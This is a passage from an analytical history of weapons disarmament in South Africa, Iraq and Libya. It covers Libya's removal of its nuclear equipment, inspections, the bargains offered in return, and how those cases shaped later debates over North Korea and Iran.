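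The evidence on intentions is less direct than the evidence on stocks. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the survey group's report, says that Iraq had no written plan for reviving the weapons and no identifiable group of planners. Saddam's subordinates understood his aim from long association with him and from a few firm spoken remarks. According to The Independent, a former science adviser expected him to restart every programme but had never heard him say explicitly that he would. Tariq Aziz, a former deputy prime minister, said that Saddam wanted people to keep knowledge "in their heads" because inspectors could find documents.

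Iraq's missile work was consistent with a government waiting for a chance to rearm. The survey group found that Iraq had bought more for its missile programmes after inspectors left in 1998 and had planned missiles with longer ranges. The loss of monitoring did the most visible damage in this area, because Iraq could hide banned missile work behind its legal short-range missiles, while its nuclear programme had no such cover. In 1996 British intelligence had estimated that Iraq could build a Scud-type missile within two years if all UN controls ended and it could buy the necessary technology and expertise.

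### What the inspectors had missed

The most important hidden items were design papers and a few centrifuge parts that Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge work, buried in a garden in Baghdad after the 1991 war. He kept them while inspectors were hurrying to destroy centrifuge rotors. The inspectors never found the buried items, and he handed them to the Americans in 2003.

Obeidi's papers and parts would probably have made rebuilding faster, because engineers could have copied proven designs instead of repeating years of trial and error. They would have become more valuable over time, as staff forgot details or retired. But Iraq would still have needed special materials, precision machines, foreign suppliers and a plant full of centrifuges. Building that plant and getting it to run would have taken longer than recovering the designs and been much easier to detect. A reasonable guess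 is that the buried items would have saved months of work, and perhaps more if most of the experienced engineers had gone.

American troops also found several thousand chemical munitions in the years after the invasion, all made before 1991 and many corroded. Some still contained dangerous agent and injured the soldiers who handled them. The pure mustard that UNSCOM had found in 1998 suggests that a few might even have been usable as weapons. However, forgotten or abandoned shells would have done almost nothing to help Iraq make new ones, so although they showed that Iraq's account was incomplete, they were not evidence that its programme had survived.

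In July 2014 Iraq told the UN secretary-general about some kilograms of uranium compounds at Mosul, which the Islamic State group had captured the previous month. Kelley says Iraq had not declared the material, and the IAEA apparently did not know about it in 2012, when the agency concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material. The oversight was embarrassing for the IAEA, but the material had little military importance. If the uranium was natural, a state would need at least 3.5 tonnes of it, as well as an enrichment plant, to reach the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

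### Did Saddam Hussein want the doubt?

According to a common explanation, Iraq's leader did not do more to prove that the country had no weapons because he wanted the doubt to deter his enemies, above all Iran. Kelley rejects this explanation and calls it disingenuous in some cases. He says that in 2002 and 2003 Iraqi officials made it abundantly clear that all nuclear activity had stopped after 1991, and offered inspectors every assistance in confirming it.

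Saddam, however, had a motive to leave his enemies uncertain about his weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, he and his generals thought that long-range chemical strikes had ended the war with Iran, and that his order to disperse such weapons had saved Baghdad from attack in 1991. In American custody in 2004, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. His word alone is not conclusive, because as a prisoner he had an interest in presenting himself as Iraq's defender.

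The two accounts describe different years, so they conflict less than they seem to. Saddam's explanation concerns his refusal to readmit inspectors between 1998 and 2002. Kelley's evidence comes mainly from the months after they returned, when Iraq opened company records and allowed its missiles to be destroyed. Saddam probably tolerated doubt about Iraq's weapons while he thought it was useful, then tried to dispel it once an invasion looked imminent.

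The United States also helped keep the suspicion alive. Kelley says that Washington pressed the Action Team as late as 2003 to state publicly that there were "unsettled issues", choosing minor ones that nobody was likely ever to resolve. American officials had also said for years that sanctions would stay in place while Saddam was in power, which gave him less reason to cooperate. When Iraq finally did want to clear up the old questions, it had little evidence left to show. UN News' *Destruction of Iraqi warheads and missiles proceeds under UN supervision* reported that in March 2003 UNMOVIC was still trying to establish what Iraq had destroyed at an airfield in 1991, and was moving bombs and fragments that diggers had recovered there.

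## How Libya's nuclear equipment was shipped abroad, and what stayed behind

In March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq, Libyan intelligence officials told British officials that Libya was willing to give up its banned weapons. Secret talks with the United Kingdom and the United States followed. On 19 December Libya announced that it would eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. By mid-March 2004 nearly all its nuclear equipment had left the country.

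### What Libya had bought

Libya began seeking nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but it lacked the industry to make them. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, Libya reportedly tried to buy finished bombs from China in 1970. In 1973 the French government stopped a French company from selling it 20 calutrons, the type of enrichment machine that Iraq later built. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge from the early 1980s until 1992, but they never got one to work.

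The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives Libya's account of its dealings with A. Q. Khan, who had headed Pakistan's enrichment laboratory. Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya decided the project was beyond its resources. Between 1989 and 1991 it bought information on an older Pakistani centrifuge, which the IAEA calls the L-1, and felt it had overpaid. It went back to Khan's network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 complete L-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more.

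Libyan engineers first ran a single L-1 centrifuge successfully in October 2000. They then began installing three cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) of 9, 19 and 64 machines. Sources disagree on whether they had finished even the smallest when Libya moved the equipment in 2002 for security reasons. Meanwhile, Libya had received two centrifuges of a more advanced type, the L-2, and ordered 5,000 more, later raising the order to 10,000. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002.

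| Stage | What Libya had in December 2003 | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate ("yellowcake") | About 2,263 tonnes from Niger | Nothing |
| Conversion into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use | A Japanese-built plant in modules, tested without uranium | Equipment for the final step |
| Stock of the gas | About 2 tonnes, imported | The other 18 tonnes it had agreed to buy |
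| Enrichment | 20 L-1 and two L-2 centrifuges, and parts for many more | Rotors for the 10,000 L-2 machines |
| Bomb design | Drawings and notes | Anyone able to evaluate them, according to Libya |

Two tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride contain less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, well short of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that the imported gas could have yielded one weapon. The full 20 tonnes would have contained almost 100 kilograms.

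American officials said they were startled by how advanced Libya's programme was. *Kadafi Fulfills Vow to Cede Nuclear Materials*, a Los Angeles Times report, quotes a diplomat in Vienna as saying it "wasn't far enough along to even call it a program". The inventory supports the diplomat's view of what Libya had achieved, since Libya had no working enrichment plant and had not enriched any uranium. But its order for 10,000 centrifuges shows that it was planning something far larger.

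### The network that supplied it

The know-how in Khan's network came from one source, while intermediaries hired companies in other countries to make the parts and arranged the shipping. The IAEA traced suppliers to 13 countries, including Malaysia, South Korea, Spain and Liechtenstein. A company that made only casings or magnets could have made them without knowing what they were for.

Hart and Kile, in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, report that a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made most of the L-2 parts that reached Libya. A Sri Lankan associate of Khan arranged the deal. Nobody had established who was making the rotors, so the network may have had another, undiscovered supplier.

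Centrifuges also need pipes, pumps and stations that feed in the gas and collect the product. Libyan engineers studied a complete set of this equipment for the 10,000 machines on a training visit to "another African country", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). The suppliers never sent it to Libya, apparently because Libya had changed its policy. The country was South Africa, where police found the equipment in September 2004 in eleven shipping containers at Tradefin, an engineering firm south of Johannesburg.

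The discovery makes it easier to believe Kelley's suspicion that former staff of the Circle bomb workshop helped the network, but it does not show that any of them worked on this order. The IAEA had agreed in 1993 not to investigate South Africa's own suppliers, and so missed a chance to learn how the country's nuclear trade worked.

In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting at American request, diverted the German-owned ship BBC China to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts on board. They missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya reported it to the IAEA, although it could easily have said nothing.

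### Three months of packing

The day after the announcement, Libyan officials briefed the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, who flew to Tripoli a week later. On 29 December Libya gave the agency a four-page outline of more than 20 years of undeclared nuclear work. It also agreed to act as though an additional protocol were already in force. American and British experts arrived on 18 January 2004 to begin removing the equipment.

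The most sensitive items left first. *Disarming Libya* (Congressional Research Service, 2006) reports that the bomb drawings left on 22 January. *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014) describes a larger flight, for which an American C-17 transport plane landed at a former US air base near Tripoli on the evening of 25 January, with its markings painted over at Libya's request. American, British and Libyan crews spent almost five hours loading 17 pallets. The cargo weighed about 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) and included uranium hexafluoride, centrifuge rotors, documents and guidance sets for five missiles.

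Sources disagree on the date of this flight. Tobey says the plane was ready to leave by 2.15 a.m. on 26 January and landed in Tennessee later that day. The Los Angeles Times and the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* give 27 January. The White House announced the flight on the 27th, which probably explains the later date.

The rest went by sea. Donald Mahley, who led the American team, had eight days in early March to load the cargo ship Industrial Challenger, but in the first three days Libyan drivers brought only 10 of the 55 trailer loads. Mahley complained to Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence, and that night the authorities closed the roads between the depots and the docks to civilian traffic. The remaining loads arrived on time. The cargo included centrifuge parts, five North Korean Scud-C missiles with their launchers,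 and more than 38 tons of a special steel used in centrifuges.

Tobey and the Congressional Research Service both put the ship's cargo at 1,000 tons or more. But the US energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, said the January flight had carried only 5 per cent of what the United States would recover, which implies a total of about 500 tonnes. He may have counted only the nuclear items and left out the missiles and launchers.

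Libya's HEU went to Russia. The Soviet Union had supplied it as fuel for the research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli. A Russian company flew the unused fuel out on 8 March. Hart and Kile give the amount as 13 kilograms, the Nuclear Threat Initiative as 16 and the Congressional Research Service as 17. Another 3 kilograms followed in July 2006, so the figure of 16 may combine the two shipments. Libya delayed the last shipment, 5.2 kilograms in used fuel, for a month before letting it leave on 21 December 2009.

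### Seals, samples and the custody of the drawings

The United States and the United Kingdom removed the equipment, and the IAEA verified what it was. Libya also accepted inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. No international body covered the missiles or any biological work, so other countries had to rely on what the three governments told them. The IAEA and the United States appear to have disagreed over what role American officials should play in the nuclear inspections.

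Inspectors had to examine the equipment before it left Libya, because once it was in crates in Tennessee they could tell what Libya had owned but not how Libya had been using it. They found the newly delivered L-2 parts still in unopened boxes, which supported Libya's claim that it had not begun to assemble them. Swabs from the conversion plant showed no trace of uranium, which matched Libya's account. Inspectors also measured the two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and found natural uranium in one and depleted uranium in the other. They sealed several items and watched the centrifuge equipment leave in March, and the IAEA kept the right to examine everything again in the United States.

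Swabs from the centrifuges showed traces of enriched uranium, including HEU, although Libya said it had never put any nuclear material in them. This was apparently because some of the machines were second-hand. At least one L-1 casing had been in service in the supplier country until 1987, and most of the traces resembled uranium found there. The IAEA wanted to take its own samples in that country to confirm this, but in August 2004 it was still waiting for permission.

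The IAEA did not want to keep the bomb drawings because it had no secure way to store them. After reportedly difficult negotiations, it agreed that they could go to the United States under its seal. According to Kelley, they remain IAEA property, to be kept in secure American and British stores. This was much safer than leaving them with the IAEA, which had lost most of its South African files. But the IAEA now depends on governments that already have nuclear weapons whenever it needs to consult the drawings.

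Nobody could be sure these were the only copies. Libya said it had received the bomb documents only on paper, a claim the IAEA considered practically impossible to prove or disprove. The centrifuge designs had come in electronic form, and Libya handed over two compact disks with full sets of drawings and said it had no others. In 2008 the IAEA warned that much of the network's sensitive information, including on weapon design, existed in electronic form, which made it easier to spread.

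### Two inspectors and a set of drawings

Kelley and a French weapons engineer checked whether Libya had started work on a bomb. They visited about 20 facilities and spent about 30 person-days in the field, the same as Kelley's estimate for the weapons inquiry in South Africa. The IAEA's lists for January and April 2004 include 28 different sites, several of which belong to the same complexes.

Inspectors had one day to study the drawings before giving them up. They used it to work out which machine tools, explosives and other equipment Libya would have needed to make the parts, and then went looking for that equipment. Libya let them into universities, missile factories, explosives plants and a factory for filling chemical bombs, though its safeguards agreement didn't require it to show any of them. The inspectors found some of these sites by studying Libya's declaration about its missiles.

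The search had clear limits. No government briefed the inspectors on the programme. They chose sites jointly with the Libyan organisation that had run the programme, and travelled in government cars with government drivers, so surprise visits were practically impossible. Kelley noticed that everything Libya had declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli. The inspectors heard rumours of North Koreans at al-Kufrah, in the far south-east, but did not consider the rumours serious enough to pursue.

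Libya said it had done nothing with the drawings, not even assessed whether they were useful. The IAEA called this surprising, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment. A government planning to enrich uranium for a bomb would normally want to know what else it needed to build one. But the drawings had arrived only about two years earlier, and Libya had no rotors for its main centrifuge order. It may have put off work on the bomb itself, and the inspectors found no workshop or laboratory that suggested otherwise.

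In 2008 the IAEA concluded that Libya's statements about its nuclear programme were "not inconsistent" with its own findings. The agency uses that phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it, and "consistent" when it has evidence that supports the statement. It judged Libya's account of its L-2 purchases "consistent" after checking it against payment and shipping records and interviews with members of the network. It judged the account of the early centrifuge work "not inconsistent" because few documents survived.

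Accounts also differ on how long Libya cooperated. Kelley says its openness ended quickly once sanctions were lifted, and that it never handed over the political documents he asked for, apparently because they would have exposed corruption. The IAEA reported in 2008 that Libya had continued to give it prompt access beyond what its agreements required, as well as detailed information on its payments to the network. The voluntary weapons visits may have ended while the nuclear inspections continued. Also in 2008, ElBaradei said the IAEA was still working towards a conclusion on undeclared material. Kelley says the agency had drawn the broader conclusion for Libya by 2018.

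### Why removal worked

Removal worked mainly because Libya could not make the equipment it was giving up. It had bought its working centrifuges abroad and could not replace them without a foreign seller. Iraq's engineers had built their own calutrons and could have built more, so inspectors there also had to worry about workshops and staff. Libya's main means of becoming less dependent on foreign sellers was a precision machine shop near Tripoli, bought through the network to support the centrifuge programme. The Americans also removed the shop's specialised tools and the steel.

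The network that had supplied Libya was also collapsing. If it had survived, Libya could have waited a few years and placed a new order. But governments had seized the BBC China's cargo, and Khan confessed on 4 February 2004, between the January flight and the March shipment. Libya's disclosures contributed to the collapse, because its payment records, crates and drawings helped investigators identify suppliers it would have needed to start again.

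Libya's consent made the work quick. Nobody had to search for the convoys, as inspectors had in Iraq, and one conversation with Kusa was enough to get the streets of Tripoli cleared. It also helped that much of the equipment was still in its boxes. Removing thousands of installed centrifuges would have taken much longer, even with the same cooperation.

An American analyst told the Los Angeles Times that the United States had taken the whole "gun factory" and not just the gun. This describes the cargo fairly, but the factory had never produced anything. The operation shows that governments can remove an imported, unfinished programme within weeks. It provides little evidence about whether they could do the same with a programme that a country has built itself and is already running.

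The engineers also stayed in Libya. Libya said foreign experts had trained some of them in welding, quality control and computer-controlled machining, but not in assembling or running centrifuges. The United States set aside $2.5 million to retrain former weapons scientists and other staff.

### The furnaces and the yellowcake

The inspectors found vacuum induction furnaces, which melt metal without exposing it to air, at Libya's missile factories. Nobody was using them for uranium, but Kelley considered them among the few important dual-use items in the country. The IAEA briefly listed the factories for regular inspection, then dropped them because they handled no nuclear material. Kelley criticises the agency for giving up access it already had. Without inspections, outsiders cannot tell whether the furnaces survived the 2011 civil war.

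The yellowcake stayed because Libya could legally keep it under safeguards. It contained 1,587 tonnes of uranium, including about 11 tonnes of uranium-235, enough in principle for hundreds of bombs. But Libya could not turn it into gas or enrich it, and moving more than 6,000 drums out of the Sahara would have been a much larger job than loading the ship.

Inspectors instead checked how much uranium there was at Sabha, in the southern desert. According to the August edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), Libyan workers spent several months rearranging the drums so that inspectors could reach them. In July 2004 the inspectors counted 6,367 drums, which matched the declared number. They measured the uranium in 160 drums chosen at random, then weighed and sampled another 23.

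The count would have revealed a single missing drum, but the sampling could more easily have missed drums with false contents. If Libya had replaced the uranium in 64 drums (1 per cent of the total), a random sample of 183 would have had about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it had replaced the uranium in only ten, the chance would have been about one in four. This was good enough for yellowcake, because ten drums hold only about 2.5 tonnes of unenriched uranium, containing about 18 kilograms of uranium-235.

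The uranium remained in Libya after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, whose government had bought it. IAEA inspectors visited Sabha in December 2011, and the agency reported that none of the declared material was missing. Two years later an army battalion was guarding about 6,400 barrels at a former military site. In March 2023 the IAEA told its member states that ten drums had disappeared from a site outside the government's control. Forces in eastern Libya soon said they had found the drums nearby. The IAEA later confirmed that most of the uranium was there, though a small amount was still missing.

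### Chemical weapons, declared and hidden

In March 2004 Libya declared about 24 tonnes of mustard agent, more than 3,500 empty bombs and well over 1,000 tonnes of raw materials. Workers crushed or otherwise destroyed the bombs within weeks. The mustard was harder to deal with. Tobey reports that American and British visitors found it in plastic jugs in three warehouses outside Tripoli, where the only visible security was a padlock. At Mahley's insistence, Libya moved about 10 tons to a military bunker in the desert south of Sirte.

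The bunker was safer, but its remoteness made destruction more expensive. In 2006 an American official put the cost at 100 million dollars. Libya cancelled a destruction contract with the United States in 2007 because it disliked the terms on liability, financing and ownership of the plant. Workers started destroying the mustard agent in October 2010 and had destroyed slightly more than half of it when the machinery broke down in February 2011, as the uprising against Gaddafi began.

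In November 2011 Libya's new authorities told the OPCW they believed they had found two stockpiles that Gaddafi's government had never declared. Inspectors confirmed in January 2012 that these were chemical weapons. The stockpiles evidently included filled munitions, because Libya had declared only empty ones in 2004 but still had 1.6 tonnes of mustard agent in projectiles, bombs and bomb cartridges in May 2013. Gaddafi's government had therefore given the OPCW an incomplete account in the same months that it was impressing the IAEA with its openness.

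This weakens any argument that Libya's nuclear declaration must have been complete because Libya was cooperating. But the nuclear declaration has better support than the chemical one, because Libya had imported its centrifuges and investigators could compare its account with the sellers' statements and the shipping papers. Libya had made its mustard agent at home, so a hidden store of shells could have left no records abroad.

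Libya finished destroying its mustard agent in January 2014. It asked for help with the remaining raw materials in 2016, and Danish ships took them out of the country that August for destruction in Germany. On 11 January 2018, 14 years after the C-17 left Tripoli with the first centrifuges, the OPCW confirmed that the last of the raw materials had been destroyed.

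## What the three governments received in return, and what other states concluded

South Africa, Iraq and Libya all expected something in return for giving up their weapons. Only Iraq's terms were published, and Saddam Hussein's government never received what it was promised.

### Three bargains

Nobody offered South Africa a formal bargain. De Klerk hoped that disarming and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would help end the country's isolation. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the treaty, but the conditions in the American sanctions law concerned apartheid, not nuclear weapons. The Security Council ended its arms embargo in May 1994, after the first election open to all races, so it is hard to say how much of South Africa's new standing came from disarmament. The clearest gain was trust on nuclear matters. Kelley notes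 that other governments trusted South Africa enough to let it keep its highly enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards, while Libya had to give up even a storage cylinder of unenriched uranium gas. In 1995 South Africa helped persuade the treaty's members to extend it indefinitely.

Resolution 687 kept the embargo on Iraq's oil in place until Iraq had disarmed. By early 1997 Iraq had forgone more than 100 billion dollars in oil revenue, according to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997). Some permanent members of the Security Council wanted to lift the embargo once the weapons were gone, as the resolution said, but the United States wanted Iraq to comply with every other UN resolution first. In spring 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, implied that sanctions would last as long as Saddam ruled. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq*,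 a chronology of the inspections, says this contradicted Resolution 687 and removed Iraq's only inducement to cooperate.

Iraq had started hiding weapons six years before Albright's 1997 statement, so the statement cannot explain that earlier deception. Iraq had other reasons to cooperate, including the threat of air strikes. But after 1997, an Iraqi official who favoured full disclosure would have struggled to say what the country would gain from it. The Security Council lifted the economic sanctions in May 2003, after the invasion had removed Saddam.

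American officials also feared that if they lifted the embargo, they could never restore it, because other permanent members might refuse to vote for it again. The Washington Institute suggested suspending it for fixed periods instead. Each extension would need a new vote, so the United States could restore the embargo with a veto if Iraq cheated. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran later used a similar device. This protects the governments that grant relief, but it also means that a single government can end the disarmed state's relief.

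The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Libya over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, which killed 270 people. It lifted them in September 2003, three months before Libya renounced its weapons, because Libya had accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to compensate the families. The United States abstained in that vote and kept its own sanctions, partly because of the weapons programmes. Flynt Leverett, a former White House official, later wrote that Washington had offered Libya an "explicit quid pro quo" to remove the American sanctions if it verifiably dismantled those programmes. The Arms Control Association's chronology of Libya shows that the rewards came in stages.

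| Date | What Libya received | How far it had disarmed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | End of the US travel ban | First planeload of nuclear equipment gone |
| April 2004 | Permission for most trade with the US | Nearly all nuclear equipment gone |
| September 2004 | End of most remaining US sanctions; release of frozen assets | Empty chemical bombs destroyed, mustard agent still in storage |
| May 2006 | Full US diplomatic relations; the way cleared for removal from the US terrorism list | Mustard agent and some reactor fuel still in Libya |

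In a June 2006 letter, Britain also promised to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, and to help Libya strengthen its defences.

### The commitment problem

Exchanges like Libya's carry a risk that political scientists call a commitment problem. The argument has four premises:

1. The disarming state gives up something that takes years to rebuild.
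2. In return it receives mostly promises, such as promises not to attack it or restore sanctions, and other governments can withdraw these within days.
3. No court or police force can make a powerful state keep its word.
4. Weapons, or the prospect of them, gave other governments a reason to be careful. Once the weapons are gone, breaking a promise costs less.

The state therefore becomes more exposed as it complies. Leaders who foresee this may refuse the bargain or keep something back. They may do so even if the other side is sincere, because they cannot be sure that it is, or that its next government will be.

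The fourth premise is the weakest, because a weapons programme can also provoke an attack. Suppose a government counts a bargain that holds as a gain of 10 and one that ends in its overthrow as a loss of 50, both compared with keeping its programme and staying safe. It should disarm only if it puts the chance of overthrow below one in six, so a promise it considers 80 per cent reliable is not good enough. But if keeping the programme carries its own 20 per cent risk of overthrow, the government can accept a risk of up to one in three from disarming. The decision therefore depends on how much disarmament changes the danger, which leaders can only guess.

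The side that grants the rewards also risks losing the other side's cooperation once it has delivered them. After sanctions had gone and oil sales had resumed, Libya had little reason to stay transparent. Kelley says its cooperation "stopped quickly", though the IAEA's account was more favourable. Libya cancelled the chemical weapons contract and delayed the removal of its last reactor fuel only after it had gained full diplomatic relations. This did not affect the centrifuges, which had already left the country, but it did affect anything that still depended on Libyan help.

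Exchanging small steps, as Libya and the United States did, limits what either side can lose at each step. It works less well for a promise not to attack, because the promise has to hold for as long as the disarmed state exists.

### Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011

Iraq only partly fits the argument, because it had disarmed after losing a war, not in exchange for a promise of safety. Still, its cooperation from late 2002 gave it no protection. It let inspectors destroy missiles weeks before a war in which it could have used them, which left it more exposed. Yet the US government justified the invasion by claiming that Iraq had not disarmed. Other leaders could conclude either that they needed a bomb quickly or that they should avoid any suspicion of wanting one.

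Gaddafi may have drawn the second conclusion. According to a 2025 opinion article on Iran in The Washington Times, he told almost every visitor that he did not want to be Saddam Hussein. Bush administration officials also stressed the invasion of Iraq, while outside experts gave more weight to years of sanctions and diplomacy. The timing gives the experts some support. In secret talks in 1999, Libya had offered to give up its chemical weapons, and it approached Britain in early March 2003, before the invasion began, although war already looked likely. If fear was Gaddafi's main motive, he most wanted safety from attack in return.

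After an uprising began in Libya in February 2011, Gaddafi's forces killed protesters, and on 17 March the Security Council authorised international intervention. NATO enforced a no-fly zone, and rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

The intervention was a response to the violence, not to anything Libya had done with its weapons. Western governments had not publicly promised in 2003 or 2004 to stay out of a Libyan civil war. The British letter did not cover conventional air strikes, and Britain joined the campaign. It is therefore hard to show that Western governments broke the disarmament bargain as it was written. But the events support the second premise. Washington had taken more than two years to restore full relations, yet within two days in February 2011 it suspended its embassy's work and the Council imposed new sanctions.

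### What Libya lost by disarming

Whether the bargain was a mistake depends on what Libya would have had in 2011 without it. Its nuclear programme was far from producing a bomb in 2003 and its supplier was about to collapse, so Libya probably would not have had one even after seven more years. Libya still had chemical weapons in 2011, but they did not deter NATO. A nuclear weapon might have, but continuing to pursue one could have brought an attack sooner.

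This weakens the claim that disarmament caused Gaddafi's fall, but it does not make promises of safety more reliable, and it does little to reassure a government that already has nuclear weapons.

South Africa is a more encouraging precedent, since it gave up finished bombs and nobody attacked it. But the main military threat it faced had receded before it began dismantling them, and it kept its highly enriched uranium. The case shows that a state without a dangerous enemy can disarm safely, but it is much weaker evidence about states that fear invasion.

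Libya also benefited. Nine months after its announcement, it could trade with the United States and use its frozen assets, and Gaddafi stayed in power for another seven years. Without the deal, his government might have faced the same uprising with less money and fewer foreign contacts.

### North Korea's reading

American officials had recommended Libya's example from the start. In February 2004 Paula DeSutter, the State Department's head of verification, told the Senate that Libya should become a model for other states. Two days later Gaddafi told African leaders that nuclear weapons made countries less secure.

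On 22 March 2011, three days after air strikes on Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. This account left out the seven years between Libya's agreement to disarm and the air strikes, and the uprising that preceded the strikes. North Korea had already tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so the statement is better evidence of how it justified its weapons than of why it built them.

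The comparison with Libya came up again in spring 2018, as President Donald Trump prepared to meet the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, said he had the Libyan disarmament of 2003 and 2004 in mind. He was referring to the method of disarmament, but for North Korea "Libya" also meant Gaddafi's later overthrow and killing. On 16 May Kim Kye Gwan, a senior North Korean diplomat, called it absurd to compare his country, which had nuclear weapons, with one that had only begun to develop them. Trump said he was not following the Libya model, but then suggested that North Korea could suffer Libya's fate if it refused a deal. The two leaders still met that June, and North Korea kept its weapons.

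In his answer, Kim Kye Gwan accepted that Libya had been years from a bomb. In his view, that gave North Korea even less reason to follow Libya's example, because North Korea had a working deterrent to lose.

### The "Libya model" and Iran

At the White House on 7 April 2025, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he would welcome a diplomatic solution with Iran if it were complete, "the way it was done in Libya". The next day he said he meant that Americans would blow up Iran's installations and dismantle all its equipment, Eichner reports in *Netanyahu outlines Israel’s demands for Iran nuclear deal ahead of US-Iran talks*. This was harsher than what happened in Libya, where most of the centrifuge equipment was taken out in crates. According to IranWire, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied that such ideas were "dreams that will never come true".

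The American position was less settled. On 14 April Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said that Iran would have to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations. According to the Arms Control Association, he said the following day that Iran would have to dismantle its enrichment programme completely.

Removing equipment would achieve less in Iran than it did in Libya. A commentator quoted in The New Arab's *Can the Libya model work for Iran’s nuclear programme?* points out that Iran's programme is home-grown and that dismantling its plants would not erase what its scientists know.

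By February 2026 Washington was demanding that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium, under terms that would never expire. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that Iran refused but offered to pause enrichment for some years or reduce it to 1.5 per cent. The National's *Nuclear deal 2.0* (2026) explains that Iran wanted to keep its centrifuges and technical capacity so that it could resume work if an agreement collapsed. The commitment problem predicts this behaviour from a distrustful government, but keeping that capacity would also make other governments doubt that Iran had given up the option of a bomb.

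The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, while nuclear talks were still under way. They had already fought a 12-day war against it in June 2025. Both attacks hit a country that had enriched uranium close to weapons grade but had no known bomb. They show that keeping an unfinished programme is dangerous, though not whether dismantling it would have been safer. But an attack during negotiations also gives Iran another reason to doubt the promises it is offered.

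Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on 17 June. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that both countries promised not to attack each other, and that Iran agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Iran wanted to keep the diluted material, while Trump still appeared to want it shipped abroad. Iran could re-enrich any material it kept if the deal failed.

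Reports differ on what Iran would get in return. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), which relied on a draft that officials read to journalists, said the deal would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. Davenport quotes the published text as committing Washington to "terminate all types of sanctions". Iran immediately received only a licence to sell oil until 21 August. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, though talks continued. Netanyahu said the memorandum did not bind Israel and still insisted that Iran give up its whole programme.

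The Libyan story has since been exaggerated. In August, Sputnik Iran's *آیا آمریکا به دنبال توافق با ایران است؟* (2026) ("Is America seeking a deal with Iran?"), a column from the Russian state outlet, claimed that European governments had signed a mutual defence treaty with Gaddafi and then bombed him. It also claimed that the uprising began about a month after inspectors had declared Libya clean. The British letter was much narrower than a defence treaty, and the IAEA had finished its investigation in September 2008, more than two years before the uprising.

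On 28 September, Press TV's *Media reports of Iran showing nuclear flexibility false* (2026) quoted an Iranian official denying that Tehran had softened its nuclear position. In early November, Al-Manar's *بقائي* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei had said Iran would not make any agreement or reopen the Strait of Hormuz until the blockade against it ended.

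## How hard each programme would have been to rebuild

South Africa, Iraq and Libya each kept part of what they would have needed to restart their weapons programmes, sometimes by choice and sometimes because nobody could take it away. They kept very different things, and the time each would have needed to rebuild also varied widely.

### The three programmes side by side

The table shows the state of each nuclear programme after the main dismantling, in the mid-1990s for South Africa and Iraq and in 2004 for Libya. The last two rows cover each country in the years that followed.

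| | South Africa | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Hundreds of kilograms of HEU | About 400 tonnes of natural uranium; no HEU | About 1,600 tonnes of natural uranium; some HEU reactor fuel until 2009 |
| Plants | Both enrichment plants closed by 1995; bomb workshops in commercial use | Enrichment and bomb plants in ruins | No working enrichment plant at any time |
| Tools | Bomb-making machines at work in ordinary industry | Dual-use machine tools on the inspectors' lists | Vacuum furnaces at missile factories; specialised tools gone |
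| Documents | Most shredded or burned; stray copies possible | Many in inspectors' hands; centrifuge designs buried in a garden | Bomb drawings abroad under IAEA seal; other copies possible |
| People | Engineers who had built working bombs, many now in other jobs | Engineers who had built calutrons and centrifuges, but no bomb | Technicians with little experience of running centrifuges |
| Suppliers | Never investigated | Many known to inspectors; sanctions and import controls in force | Khan's network, which was collapsing |
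| Monitoring | IAEA safeguards without a break since 1991 | Intensive until December 1998, then none for almost four years | IAEA inspections, with wider access at first |
| Will to rebuild | No sign of any since 1990 | Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild once sanctions ended | No sign of any after 2003 |

Some of these things are much harder to replace than others, so adding up the rows would not show which country was closest to a bomb. It is more useful to ask which of them, if returned, would have saved each government the most time.

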